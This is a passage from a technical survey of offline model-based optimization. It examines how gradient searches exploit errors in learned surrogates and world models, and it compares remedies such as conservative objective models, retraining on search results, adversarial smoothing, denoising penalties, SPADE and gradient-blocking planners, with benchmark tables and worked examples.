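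Ma and Zhao offer a checkable guarantee based on the share of random candidates that a surrogate overestimates. It applies to any surrogate, however it was trained, but establishing that share requires true measurements. The guarantee does not cover the end points of a gradient search, because they are not random candidates.

### Results on seven design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks:

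- Four have continuous designs: superconducting materials, the bodies of two walking robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot (Hopper).
- Three have discrete designs: a fluorescent protein (GFP) and two kinds of DNA sequence (TF Bind 8 and UTR).

Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the best true value among them, averaged over eight runs.

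COMs had a normalized average score of 0.985. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates, scored 0.852, and plain gradient ascent on one surrogate scored 0.750.

These averages are simple means of the seven task scores, and they depend heavily on Hopper, the only task on which most of the better methods scored above 1. The COM score on Hopper was about 1.3 times the previous best of 1.586, which accounts for roughly half of COMs' lead over the next best method. Without Hopper, COMs would average about 0.81. CbAS, an older method that trains a generative model of plausible designs, would average 0.79, although it is far behind COMs when all seven tasks are included. Hopper also has by far the most dimensions, so small errors in many directions should harm an ordinary surrogate most there. The COM result on Hopper fits the theory, but it is evidence from only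 one task.

Plain ascent did as well or better on some of the other tasks. On TF Bind 8 it scored 0.977, against 0.945 for COMs. The two methods tied at 0.864 on GFP. On UTR they scored 0.695 and 0.699, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The best of 128 designs is a poor measure of how often the search ends in a spurious optimum, so the following table gives the median design's true score on six of the tasks. The two methods were close on the seventh, GFP.

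| Task | Best design in the data | Median design, plain ascent | Median design, COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

The penalty helps a lot on the three robot tasks, where plain ascent usually produces designs far worse than the best one in the data. On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, plain ascent already improves on the data, and the penalty does more harm than good. Even with the penalty, the median Hopper design is much worse than the best known one.

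On three of the tasks (Superconductor, GFP and UTR), the "true" score also comes from a learned model, trained on a larger data set than the surrogate. The GFP and UTR models have rank correlations of about 0.85 and 0.86 with held-out data. All three models can also be wrong about unusual designs, so a high score on these tasks is weaker evidence than one on the robot tasks, where a simulator computes the score.

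The clearest evidence that the penalty works as intended is a plot of the designs' true value against the number of ascent steps. With an ordinary surrogate, the true value reached a good level but soon declined with further steps, while with a conservative objective model (COM) it stayed high. This matters most to someone who can't measure designs during the ascent and so can't tell when to stop.

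In another test, Trabucco and colleagues varied τ and found that larger values made the search more stable. This is hard to explain, because a larger τ permits more predicted improvement and should make the model less pessimistic.

### Standing in later comparisons

*Design-Bench* (2022), which introduced the tasks used in these tests, noted that simple methods such as plain gradient ascent did comparatively well, and called for more careful tuning and standardization. Two comparisons from 2026, each ranking several methods on six tasks by the best of 128 designs, gave similar results.

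*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 methods, including its own SPADE, a surrogate that becomes more pessimistic with distance from the data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods using only the worst 1% of the usual data, which for Ant is about 100 designs.

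| Comparison | Task | COMs | Plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Superconductor | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| | Ant | 0.878 | 0.293 |
| | D'Kitty | 0.929 | 0.860 |
| | Language model data mixture | 0.815 | 0.998 |
| | TF Bind 8 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| | TF Bind 10 | 0.755 | 0.732 |
| | **Mean rank out of 24** | **15.3** | **14.0** |
| Fadhel and colleagues | Ant | 0.908 | 0.734 |
| | D'Kitty | 0.705 | 0.831 |
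| | TF Bind 8 | 0.438 | 0.782 |
| | RNA, first target | 0.279 | 0.475 |
| | RNA, second target | 0.278 | 0.497 |
| | RNA, third target | 0.293 | 0.317 |
| | **Mean rank out of 10** | **6.08** | **5.17** |

COMs are no longer among the leading methods. SPADE had a mean rank of 2.8 in the larger comparison, and Fadhel and colleagues' new method had 1.33 in the smaller one. In both cases the researchers were comparing their own method with older ones, which usually favours the new method, but this doesn't explain why COMs rank below plain ascent.

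In the larger comparison, plain ascent has a better mean rank than COMs because of a single task. COMs beat plain ascent on four of the six tasks, but on the data mixture task plain ascent came third and COMs came twentieth. Without that task, the mean ranks are about 14 for COMs and 16 for plain ascent. The data mixture task is to choose the proportions of five text sources for training a language model. With only five dimensions, small errors can add up in few directions, so a defence against them helps less.

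Yang and colleagues also took many of the older methods' scores from a 2025 paper by Dao and colleagues, so their comparison isn't wholly independent of earlier ones. Scores also change between papers. For example, plain ascent scored 0.977 on TF Bind 8 in the original COM results but 0.923 here, which is enough to reverse its ranking relative to COMs.

The small-data result is less favourable, as COMs won on Ant but lost on the other five tasks. No single task accounts for the difference. About 100 designs give a surrogate little reliable information about which improvements are real, and the penalty suppresses real improvements along with false ones.

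*Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to surrogates that run on quantum computers. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) cites COMs but takes a simpler approach, leaving the surrogate's training unchanged and ruling out wing shapes too far from their 20 nearest neighbours in the data.

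### Excessive caution

Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that if α is too large, the search never leaves the data. A small invented example shows how this happens even when the surrogate has no errors for the pessimism to guard against.

Suppose there are only two possible designs, an ordinary one with 90% of the measurements and a good one with 10%. After rescaling, the good design is 3.33 standard deviations better. All the measurements are exact. Let d be the good design's predicted advantage, and suppose the ascent always ends at the design with the higher prediction. For positive d, the COM loss is then

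0.045(d − 3.33)² + 0.9αd,

and its minimum is at d = 3.33 − 10α. With α = 0.1 the predicted advantage falls to 2.33. From α = 0.33 upwards it is zero, and the search has no reason to prefer the good design.

The limit τ is gentler. It requires 0.9d ≤ τ, so with τ = 0.5 the predicted advantage is 0.56. This is a sixth of the true advantage, but the good design still ranks first. In a real design space, real and false improvements are subject to the same limit, and the false ones won't necessarily shrink more.

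The best evidence that COMs can be too cautious in practice is their TF Bind 8 score in the small-data comparison. They scored 0.438 in every run, almost the same as the best design in the full data set (0.439). The searches in this comparison start from designs in the full data set, without access to their measured values. A search that returned its starting designs unchanged would score about the same.

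The conservative penalty may not be the whole cause. Match-Opt, another method in the comparison, trains a surrogate to reproduce slopes and has no such penalty, yet it also scored 0.438, with hardly any variation. DNA sequences are discrete, so a small movement in the continuous representation may not change a single letter. A weak or badly scaled gradient can therefore leave a search at its starting point even without a conservative penalty.

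Excessive caution also can't explain the poor score on the data mixture task. The best mixture in the data scores 1.000, and a COM search is supposed to start from the best known design. If the search had barely moved, it would have scored close to 1 instead of 0.815.

Fadhel and colleagues make a different criticism, that training surrogates to match values wastes effort. Adding a constant to a function doesn't change where its maximum is, so they argue that a surrogate for gradient search should match slopes instead. Their criticism applies to the regression term of a COM but not to its penalty, which is the difference between two averages of f and so stays the same when a constant is added to f.

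### Contrastive divergence without the noise

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, show that the COM penalty is nearly the same as an older way of training density models. With f = −E, the penalty becomes

α · (mean of E at the data − mean of E at the end points).

A step that reduces it changes the weights θ in the direction

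α · (−mean of ∇θE at the data + mean of ∇θE at the end points).

Apart from the factor α, this is the likelihood gradient for an energy model, with the end points of the ascent in place of samples from the model. Contrastive divergence makes a similar replacement, using the end points of short Langevin chains started at the data. The COM step x ← x + η∇f(x) equals x ← x − η∇E(x), the Langevin step at T = 0, so the penalty is contrastive divergence without the noise.

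The regression term also has a probabilistic meaning. Apart from a constant, −½(y − f(x))² is the log-probability of measuring y if measurements follow a bell curve with mean f(x) and standard deviation 1. Training a COM therefore approximately maximizes

log p(y | x) + α · log p(x), with p(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z.

The same output f(x) must be both the predicted value of a design and, up to a constant, the logarithm of its probability.

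Beckham and Pal define the probability of sampling a design as proportional to exp(f(x)), where f(x) is the design's predicted value, but they say several times that it is proportional to f(x) itself. Under their definition, a design with f = 11 is 2.7 times as likely as one with f = 10. If probability were proportional to f(x), it would be only 1.1 times as likely. Also, f(x) can be negative, which a probability can't be.

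Like contrastive divergence, COM training corrects the energy only where short chains from the data go. In the earlier example, the ascent stops at x₂ = −4, so the penalty would leave the hole at x₂ = −20 unchanged. A much longer final search, or one that starts somewhere else, could still find it.

Leaving out the noise helps when the final search is also a minimization. Noisy samples can miss a deep but narrow region, whereas a noiseless chain follows the slope into it, however small its volume, if a downhill path leads there from the data. The COM penalty therefore falls on the points that a gradient search would reach.

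The drawback is that nothing moves the chain sideways once the slope is correct. Beckham and Pal propose *stochastic COMs*, which restore the noise at T = 1. In the two-variable example, 50 noisy steps end at values of x₂ with mean −4 and standard deviation 4. The average of x₂² is 32 instead of 16, so one update raises b to 0.32 on average instead of 0.16. The noise also keeps moving samples off the line after a reaches zero, so training continues to raise b where an ordinary COM would stop.

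But the noise worsens the conflict between value and probability. In the example with two designs, an ordinary COM can at most erase the predicted advantage of the good design. A stochastic COM with accurate sampling gives the ordinary design a higher f than the good one if α is above 0.75, because the ordinary design is nine times as common in the data and the likelihood term raises f for common designs. A search for the highest f would then return the ordinary design.

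### Three variants on a spiral

Beckham and Pal demonstrate the conflict with points in a plane. The data lie on a spiral, and a point off the spiral counts as invalid. The reward is highest at the centre, which is not on the spiral, so the best valid points are those at its inner end. (The printed reward is the sum of exp(x₁²) and exp(x₂²), which is lowest at the centre. It needs a minus sign in each exponent to match the text and the experiment.)

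They trained small networks with chains of 100 steps and compared three variants:

| Variant | Training and sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original COM | One network, gradient ascent without noise | Samples collect at a few points |
| Stochastic COM | One network, Langevin dynamics | Samples are more varied, but no tested α puts them both on the spiral and near the centre |
| Decoupled COM | Separate networks for probability and reward, Langevin dynamics | With a moderate weight on reward, most samples lie on the inner part of the spiral |

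With α = 0, the one-network model is an ordinary regression surrogate, and its gradient points to the invalid centre. With α = 50, the gradient points to the spiral, but the model has little preference for the spiral's inner end. Intermediate values did not give both a gradient that points to the spiral and a clear preference for its inner end.

A *decoupled COM* avoids the compromise by training an energy model p(x) on the designs alone and a separate regression network r(x) on the rewards. It then samples from a density proportional to

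p(x) · exp(w · r(x)),

where w sets the weight on reward. This is the earlier formula for reweighting a base distribution, with energy −r and temperature 1/w. The centre of the spiral has a higher reward than the inner end but a lower probability under p. If moving to the centre raises r by 0.5 and lowers log p by 10, the inner end remains more likely as long as w is below 20. A larger w makes the invalid centre more likely, so decoupling makes the balance easier to adjust but doesn't remove the need to choose it.

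The experiment is a good illustration but weak evidence about real design problems. It is two-dimensional, and the paper judges the variants by pictures of their samples, not by a numerical score. The generation runs the paper describes also started from random points and took 50,000 steps, 500 times as many as the training chains. Trabucco and colleagues start from the best design in the data and use the same number of steps as in training, so the spiral result doesn't show that a COM fails when used as they intended.

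Decoupling also removes the pessimism from the reward network. In a decoupled COM, r is an ordinary regression model that can be badly wrong away from the data, and only a low p(x) keeps the sampler out of those regions. Training p by contrastive divergence still leaves its errors far from the data uncorrected. Beckham and Pal expect score matching at many noise levels to give a more robust p, but they did not test it.

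## Retraining on the search's finds and holding the search near the data

The choice among the remaining remedies depends mainly on whether anyone can still evaluate the reference objective. If so, the most direct remedy is to evaluate it at the points where the search ends and train on the results. If not, an engineer can smooth the learned energy or keep the search near the data.

### Measuring where the search ends

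The two-variable example shows how much measuring the true energy helps. The true energy contains the term 10x₂², which the model replaces with a·x₂ + b·x₂², where initially a = 0.5 and b = 0. Suppose someone measures the true energy where the search ends, makes the smallest change to a and b that fits the measurement, and repeats both steps at the new minimum.

| Measurements so far | a | b | x₂ where the search ends | True energy there |
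|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | 160 |
| 1 | −1.88 | 9.53 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Two measurements recover the true energy exactly. The conservative objective model (COM), by contrast, never learned the true b.

The end point of a search is also an unusually informative place to measure. Suppose the model has a false slope of 0.01 in each of 10,000 directions and the data already determine all the other slopes. A gradient search moves in the direction in which the false slopes add up. If the error is linear, changing the model as little as possible to fit one measurement at the end point removes all of the error. A measurement in a random direction would remove, on average, one ten-thousandth of the squared length of the vector of false slopes.

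Real errors are rarely linear, and a corrected model sends the search somewhere new, so in practice this remedy takes several rounds.

### Online world modeling

Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to planners, under the name *online world modeling*:

1. Take a recorded trajectory, and use its first state as the start and its last state as the goal.
2. Plan from start to goal by gradient descent on the current world model.
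3. Carry out the planned actions in a simulator and encode the frames it produces.
4. Add the planned actions and the true states to a new data set, and train the world model on it.
5. Repeat with another trajectory.

The method needs only the true consequences of the plans the search finds, not a correct plan for any of the problems. For PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, it used 6,000 plans of 25 simulator steps each, or about 150,000 steps in total. It used 500 plans for PointMaze, where a ball moves through a maze, and 1,920 for Wall.

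They compared the result with their second method, *adversarial world modeling*, which needs no simulator during training. For each task, the table gives the percentage of 50 problems that a gradient-based planner using Adam solved.

| Task | Planning | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Single plan | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PushT | Replanning | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Single plan | 24 | 14 | 70 |
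| PointMaze | Replanning | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| Wall | Single plan | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | Replanning | 80 | 80 | 94 |

Online retraining clearly helped in only one of the six rows, which is surprising because it seemed to fix the errors it was aimed at. On PushT, the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, and retraining removed this difference. But the difference would also disappear if the model became less accurate on recorded trajectories.

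Another possible reason is that the planner still got trapped in poor local minima. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is less prone to this, and on PushT its single-plan success rose from 78% to 90% after online retraining. Gradient descent therefore failed to find good plans that CEM could find with the retrained model.

On PointMaze, however, online retraining reduced CEM's single-plan success from 90% to 62%. All the new data came from the gradient-based planner, and CEM may have reached errors that those plans did not cover. It is safer to retrain on data from the same search that will be used afterwards.

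Using CEM on Wall, Agrawal and colleagues could reproduce only 32% single-plan success with the original model, although its developers had reported 74%. Online retraining raised success to 54%, while adversarial retraining left it at 30%. A fault that Tian and colleagues found on Wall, where the stored positions understate how far each action moves the agent, could explain this difference if it is also present in these recordings. New simulator runs could correct the fault, but perturbing the old recordings could not. Neither group tested this explanation.

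The main drawback of online world modeling is that it needs a simulator. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, and a real robot would have to carry out every bad plan. The method typically fails because the search moves on to errors that the latest round of training did not correct, so the step-by-step test is worth repeating after each round.

### Hyperactive learning

Several years earlier, chemists were already retraining learned potentials on what their simulations found. A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms according to the forces on them. When those forces come from a learned potential, the simulation can fall into deep, unphysical minima in regions without enough training data. In *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022) call these minima "holes".

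The usual remedy was *active learning*. The simulation runs until the potential's prediction looks unreliable, then a DFT calculation supplies the true energy and forces, and the researcher refits the potential. This slows down as the potential improves, because an ordinary simulation takes longer to reach an unreliable prediction.

Hyperactive learning speeds it up by running the simulation on a different energy,

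E_HAL = E − τσ,

where σ is the estimated uncertainty of E and τ sets the strength of the bias. For example, suppose structure A has energy 1.0 and uncertainty 0.1, and structure B has energy 1.5 and uncertainty 2. With τ = 0.5, their biased energies are 0.95 and 0.5, so the simulation now favours B. Once DFT has supplied B's true energy, its uncertainty falls and so does the bias. A final search with no measurements left should do the opposite and minimize E + τσ, which makes uncertain candidates less attractive.

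The method needed very little data. For an alloy of aluminium and silicon, van der Oord and colleagues started with 10 structures and finished with 88, each of 32 atoms, and the resulting potential predicted the melting temperature accurately. For a polymer, they trained on isolated chains of 2 to 32 units and predicted the density of a chain of 200 units to experimental accuracy. These are good tests of ordinary physical behaviour, but they don't show that a thorough search for low energy would find no holes.

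The uncertainty estimate comes from the disagreement among a committee of potentials fitted to the same data. The committee adds little computation here because the potentials are linear in their parameters and share the most computationally demanding step. Separate neural networks would each need a full evaluation. A large bias strength τ can push the simulation into structures with absurdly high energy, so Van der Oord and colleagues adjust τ automatically during the run.

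A committee can't reveal a spurious minimum that all its members share. Liu and colleagues' comparison of three potentials suggests that this limitation is serious, since even unanimous predictions of instability were usually wrong.

The rule for requesting a DFT calculation has another weakness. If fᵢ is the committee's relative disagreement about the force on atom i, the printed rule requests a calculation when

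exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) > 0.5

for some atom. In a 32-atom structure where the committee agrees perfectly about the other 31 atoms, fᵢ must exceed 3.4, which means a disagreement more than three times the size of the force itself. If all the atoms are equally uncertain, the ratio is 1/32 for each and the rule never requests a calculation, however large the uncertainty. Anyone who reuses the rule should add an absolute limit on fᵢ.

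A closely related study, which appeared at almost the same time, also biased simulations towards uncertainty. The problem persisted after both studies, and three years later Cărare and colleagues found unphysical minima in all seven learned potentials they examined.

### Adversarial world modeling

Without new measurements, training can still make the energy smoother. Adversarial world modeling changes the recorded states and actions slightly, in the way that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains on the result. With z for the encoded state, a for the action and z′ for the recorded next state, the loss is the average over the data of

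max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum is over changes of at most ε_z and ε_a in each coordinate. One gradient step finds an approximate maximum.

This loss penalizes many small false slopes that barely affect the ordinary training loss. If a prediction has a false slope of 0.01 in each of 10,000 inputs, moving every input by 0.05 in its worst direction shifts the prediction by 5. Training to reduce that shift flattens the slopes that a gradient search would otherwise follow.

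The target z′ stays the same when the action changes, which is strictly wrong. Suppose an action a moves an agent by 2a, actions are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the model predicts a movement of w·a. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives the correct value, w = 2, for ε_a up to about 0.8. At ε_a = 1 it gives w = 1, so the model underestimates every movement by half, as on Wall.

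Agrawal and colleagues used much smaller changes, with action settings between 0.02 and 0.08. In their tests on Wall, larger changes to the actions did not consistently do harm, so a real network may be less sensitive than this example. However, changing the encoded image by half a standard deviation or more could reduce success considerably.

The results are the best evidence for smoothing. Success with Adam rose in all six rows of the earlier table, and from 42% to 76% on another task, Reacher. With replanning, gradient-based planning on the adversarial model matched or beat CEM on the original model in PushT, PointMaze and Wall, and took about a tenth of the time.

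Training requires about twice as many gradient computations as usual. Using two or three gradient steps to find the worst changes more precisely took longer and brought no consistent benefit.

The method has two main gaps. It smooths the model only around the recorded trajectories, so a long search can still leave the smooth region. It also can't correct a consistent mistake in the recordings, because a smooth model can still be wrong. Single-plan success on Wall is 34%, which is far better than 10%, but about two plans in three still fail.

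### Random descents in energy-based transformers

Gladstone and colleagues train their energy-based transformers through the same descent that the models use to make predictions. They compare the end point of each descent with a known answer and adjust the network by differentiating through all the steps. An engineer searching for an unknown best design has no known answer to compare with.

The researchers add three things to make the energy smoother. A *replay buffer* stores the results of earlier descents so that later ones can continue from them, which imitates longer searches. Random noise in the steps makes the descents cover more of the space. The researchers also vary the size and number of steps at random.

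They tested each addition by removing it and measuring how much extra computation improved predictions on text unlike the training data. The extra computation was a longer descent, either alone or combined with choosing the lowest-energy of several results.

| Training | Longer descent | Longer descent and lowest of several |
|---|---|---|
| All additions | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |
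| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

The random step size matters most. Without it, longer descents made predictions slightly worse, which is the usual sign of a search following model error. A fixed number of steps has a similar effect, as it did in Nijkamp and colleagues' image models.

The evidence for the replay buffer and the noise is weaker. Removing either one lowers the combined test result by at most 1.7 percentage points and more than doubles the gain from lengthening the descent alone. The noise does seem to make energies more comparable between end points. Choosing the lowest-energy result added 11.5 points with noise and subtracted 0.2 without it. But the table covers one data set and gives no error bars, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

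These techniques require second derivatives and several gradient steps for every training example. They also protect only against searches similar to those used in training, so a much longer descent or a different optimizer has to be tested separately.

### A denoising penalty

An engineer who can't retrain the model can add a penalty to the search instead. A *denoising autoencoder* is a network that learns to remove random noise from its inputs. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, train one on the same recorded trajectories as the world model. The planner then minimizes

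E(a) + α Σₜ ‖g(xₜ) − xₜ‖²,

where xₜ is a short window of predicted states and planned actions, and g is the denoiser. The denoiser should barely change a familiar window but should change an unfamiliar one a lot.

A known result about denoising justifies this. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the best possible denoiser is

g(x) = x + s²∇log p(x),

where p is the density of the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more familiar inputs. If the data lie exactly on the line x₂ = 0, the ideal denoiser sets x₂ to zero, so the penalty is αx₂². In the regression example, this has the same effect as increasing b by α, so the search ends closer to the data.

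Boney and colleagues first demonstrate the problem on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kPa. A gradient search on the learned model produced abrupt valve movements that pushed the pressure in the simulator above the limit.

Their main numbers come from Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained three world models and ran five episodes on each:

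| Search | Average reward |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Adam failed without the penalty, because it drove the simulator into unstable states, but got a good result with it. The improvement for CEM is less certain, because it is smaller than the variation between runs. On Cartpole, which has far fewer control variables, neither search exploited the model noticeably, and the penalty made little difference.

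Replanning hid the problem on Wall but made it worse on Half-cheetah. The Half-cheetah planner starts each new search from the previous plan rather than afresh, so minimization steps accumulate from one action to the next.

### When the search exploits the penalty

Any penalty network has its own errors, which a search can also exploit. Boney and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a denoiser is safe because, unlike most density models, it learns the gradient of the log-density directly.

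This reply is not convincing. In their experiments, the planner minimizes the size of the correction, which is an ordinary learned function. The correction is zero wherever the denoiser leaves its input unchanged, which can happen at a very unlikely point even if the denoiser is perfect.

Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution centred at −5 and half from one centred at 5, and that both distributions and the noise have standard deviation 1. At zero, the pull towards one cluster cancels the pull towards the other, so g(0) = 0 and the penalty vanishes. Yet the noisy data are about 260 times less dense there than at the centre of either cluster. A planner could therefore choose a point halfway between two familiar manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, without incurring a penalty.

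The penalty also covers only short windows, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary actions, like those in the bad plans on Cube. The round-trip check relies on a second network, which a long search can also exploit.

### When the restraint is too tight

A penalty can measure distance from the data perfectly and still make the result worse. Suppose all the data lie very close to (0, 0) and the true energy is (x₁ − 3)² + 10x₂², so lowering the true energy requires moving away from the data. The model has learned the first term correctly but has replaced the second with a false linear term, 0.5x₂. The search minimizes the model's energy plus α(x₁² + x₂²).

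| α | x₁ | x₂ | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.73 | −2.5 | 62.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.025 | 7.4 |

The true energy at the data is 9. A weak penalty makes the result much worse than the starting point, and a strong one gives up most of the possible improvement. The best α is about 0.8, but an engineer can't find it from the learned energy alone and needs some true measurements. Boney and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune, which is feasible for a robot in a simulator but requires new measurements in a design problem.

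The same trade-off applies to other restraints that use density, including decoupled COMs and sampling from a base distribution reweighted by energy.

### SPADE's support-proximity term

SPADE, a method from Yang and colleagues, is meant to build the restraint into the surrogate. It uses a diffusion model to predict a range of possible scores for each design. The search maximizes the predicted mean minus the predicted standard deviation, μ − σ. With E = −μ, this is equivalent to minimizing the pessimistic energy E + σ.

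The support-proximity term is meant to lower the mean and raise the uncertainty far from the data. Let R be the distance from a design to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the data, and let d = ln R. Training penalizes

- any mean that is above the average score of the neighbours by more than 0.02d
- any standard deviation below 0.02 + 0.005d.

As printed, the loss doesn't do what the researchers intend. It applies only to designs in the data set, so it affects unfamiliar designs only indirectly. The mean it allows without a penalty also grows with distance from the data, and faster than the uncertainty it requires. The highest μ − σ that avoids a penalty therefore rises with distance, from 0.020 below the neighbours' average at R = 1 to about 0.015 above it at R = 10.

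Yang and colleagues prove that their restraint is approximately equivalent to adding a term for the density of the data. But the proof subtracts the distance allowance from the predicted mean, whereas the loss adds it to the permitted mean. They say the proof motivates the design but does not justify the full algorithm.

The term may still help, since it pulls predictions towards the average of nearby designs and makes the surrogate smoother. The researchers tested the term by removing it. In the table, the basic version also lacks a second addition, which trains the surrogate to predict average scores and rankings accurately. The scores are again for the best of 128 designs.

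| Task | Basic version | Without proximity term | Full SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.519 | 0.538 | 0.546 |
| Ant | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.978 |
| D'Kitty | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Language model data mixture | 0.957 | 0.979 | 1.019 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.915 |

The proximity term raised the score on all six tasks, by 0.019 on average, but the increase was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only on Ant. Even there, the basic version already scored 0.932, compared with 0.293 for plain gradient ascent in the same study. Most of SPADE's advantage on Ant must therefore come from something else, such as the pessimistic score or the evolutionary search, which starts from good designs and doesn't follow gradients.

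Searching with SPADE takes a lot of computation. It scores each candidate with 256 samples from the diffusion model, so 100 generations of 128 candidates require about 3.3 million samples. Distances to neighbours also become harder to use in many dimensions, a problem Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

### Blocking the state gradients

Some planners treat the intermediate states of a plan as variables that the search can change directly. They minimize

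Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²,

where F is the world model and the first and last states stay fixed at the start and the goal. This allows the computer to evaluate all the steps at once, but it also gives the search many more ways to exploit the model.

In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) took states far from the goal and changed each one slightly along the model's gradient. The model then predicted that doing nothing would lead to the goal in a single step. An action in their tasks has two numbers, while an encoded image has far more, so small errors can add up in many more directions in the encoded image.

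The GRASP planner blocks gradients through the model's state input by treating sₜ as a constant when it differentiates F(sₜ, aₜ). The search can still change an action to get a better predicted outcome and move the next state towards that outcome, but it can't alter a state just to exploit the model's errors.

The researchers prove that no differentiable loss can both ignore the state gradients and have minima only at plans consistent with the world model. GRASP blocks these gradients in its updates, so it also needs a term that pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal and, every 100 steps, a short run of ordinary gradient descent on the actions, with all the states predicted from the real starting point. This descent does use state gradients, but it can change the states only by changing the actions.

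GRASP also adds noise to the states to escape local minima. Psenka and colleagues tested these choices on PushT with plans of 40 steps:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| GRASP | 59.0% |
| State gradients not blocked | 46.6% |
| No noise | 54.8% |
| Twice the noise | 50.6% |
| No ordinary descent | 1.6% |

With 500 trials per setting, the effect of blocking is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Psenka and colleagues measured success in the learned world model, not in a simulator. Their test detects plans whose intermediate states are impossible according to the model, but it would count a plan as successful if it worked in the model and failed in reality.

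The same limitation applies to the comparison with CEM. At 40 steps, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials and CEM in 61.4%, but GRASP was about four times as fast. At 80 steps, GRASP succeeded in 10.4% and CEM in 2.8%. These results show that GRASP is a stronger search for long plans, but its plans still need to be tested against a simulator.

### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Typical failure |
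|---|---|---|
| A simulator can evaluate thousands of candidates | Retrain on the search's finds, in several rounds | The search moves to new errors |
| Each evaluation is costly, but about a hundred are possible | Measure where a committee of models disagrees | All the models share an error |
| Only a few dozen evaluations are possible | Stop the search early | The best stopping point differs between problems |
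| No simulator, but the world model can be retrained | Adversarial world modeling | Mistakes in the recordings remain |
| The world model can't be retrained | Denoising penalty or round-trip check | The search exploits the second network |
| Only a fixed table of designs is available | SPADE, or a COM if there are many dimensions | Pessimism suppresses real improvements |
| Every training example has a known answer | Training descents with random step sizes and lengths | Longer or different searches remain untested |
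| The planner changes states directly | Block the state gradients | Plans can still exploit the model through their actions |

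## When the energy is accurate and its minimum is still a bad answer

The remedies so far are meant to correct errors in the learned energy, but a density model can have a bad minimum even if E(x) is exactly the negative logarithm of the data's density. The candidate with the lowest energy can still look unlike anything in the data. Such a minimum is *atypical* but not spurious, because its low energy is correct under the reference objective (the true density).

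### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose each candidate is a list of 1,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Up to a constant, the exact energy is

E(x) = ½‖x‖² = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²).

When the 1,000 coordinates of x are independent standard normals, the energy ‖x‖²/2 is lowest at the origin, where it is 0. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so ‖x‖² has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. Samples therefore lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, and their energies are near 500, give or take 22.

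The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, but there is hardly any space near the origin. The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to

r⁹⁹⁹ · exp(−r²/2),

where the first factor comes from the volume of a thin shell and the second from the density. The product peaks at about 31.6. The probability that a sample falls within 25 of the origin is below 10⁻²⁰, so nobody will ever draw one that resembles the minimum. If the numbers were pixels, every sample would be a grainy picture and the minimum would be a blank one.

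The *typical set* is the region that holds nearly all the samples. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates it with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.08%. Each sequence with 14 heads is 161 times less likely, but there are 38,760 of them. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of over 53%.

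An atypical minimum isn't always a bad answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the reason a random draw never produces the mode (the most probable outcome) from the reasons one might not want it. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give an example where the mode is better than the samples. In a collection of 100-word stories, each word has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. A typical story has about ten mistakes, and only one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story has none. (The paper gives the chance of a clean story as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.)

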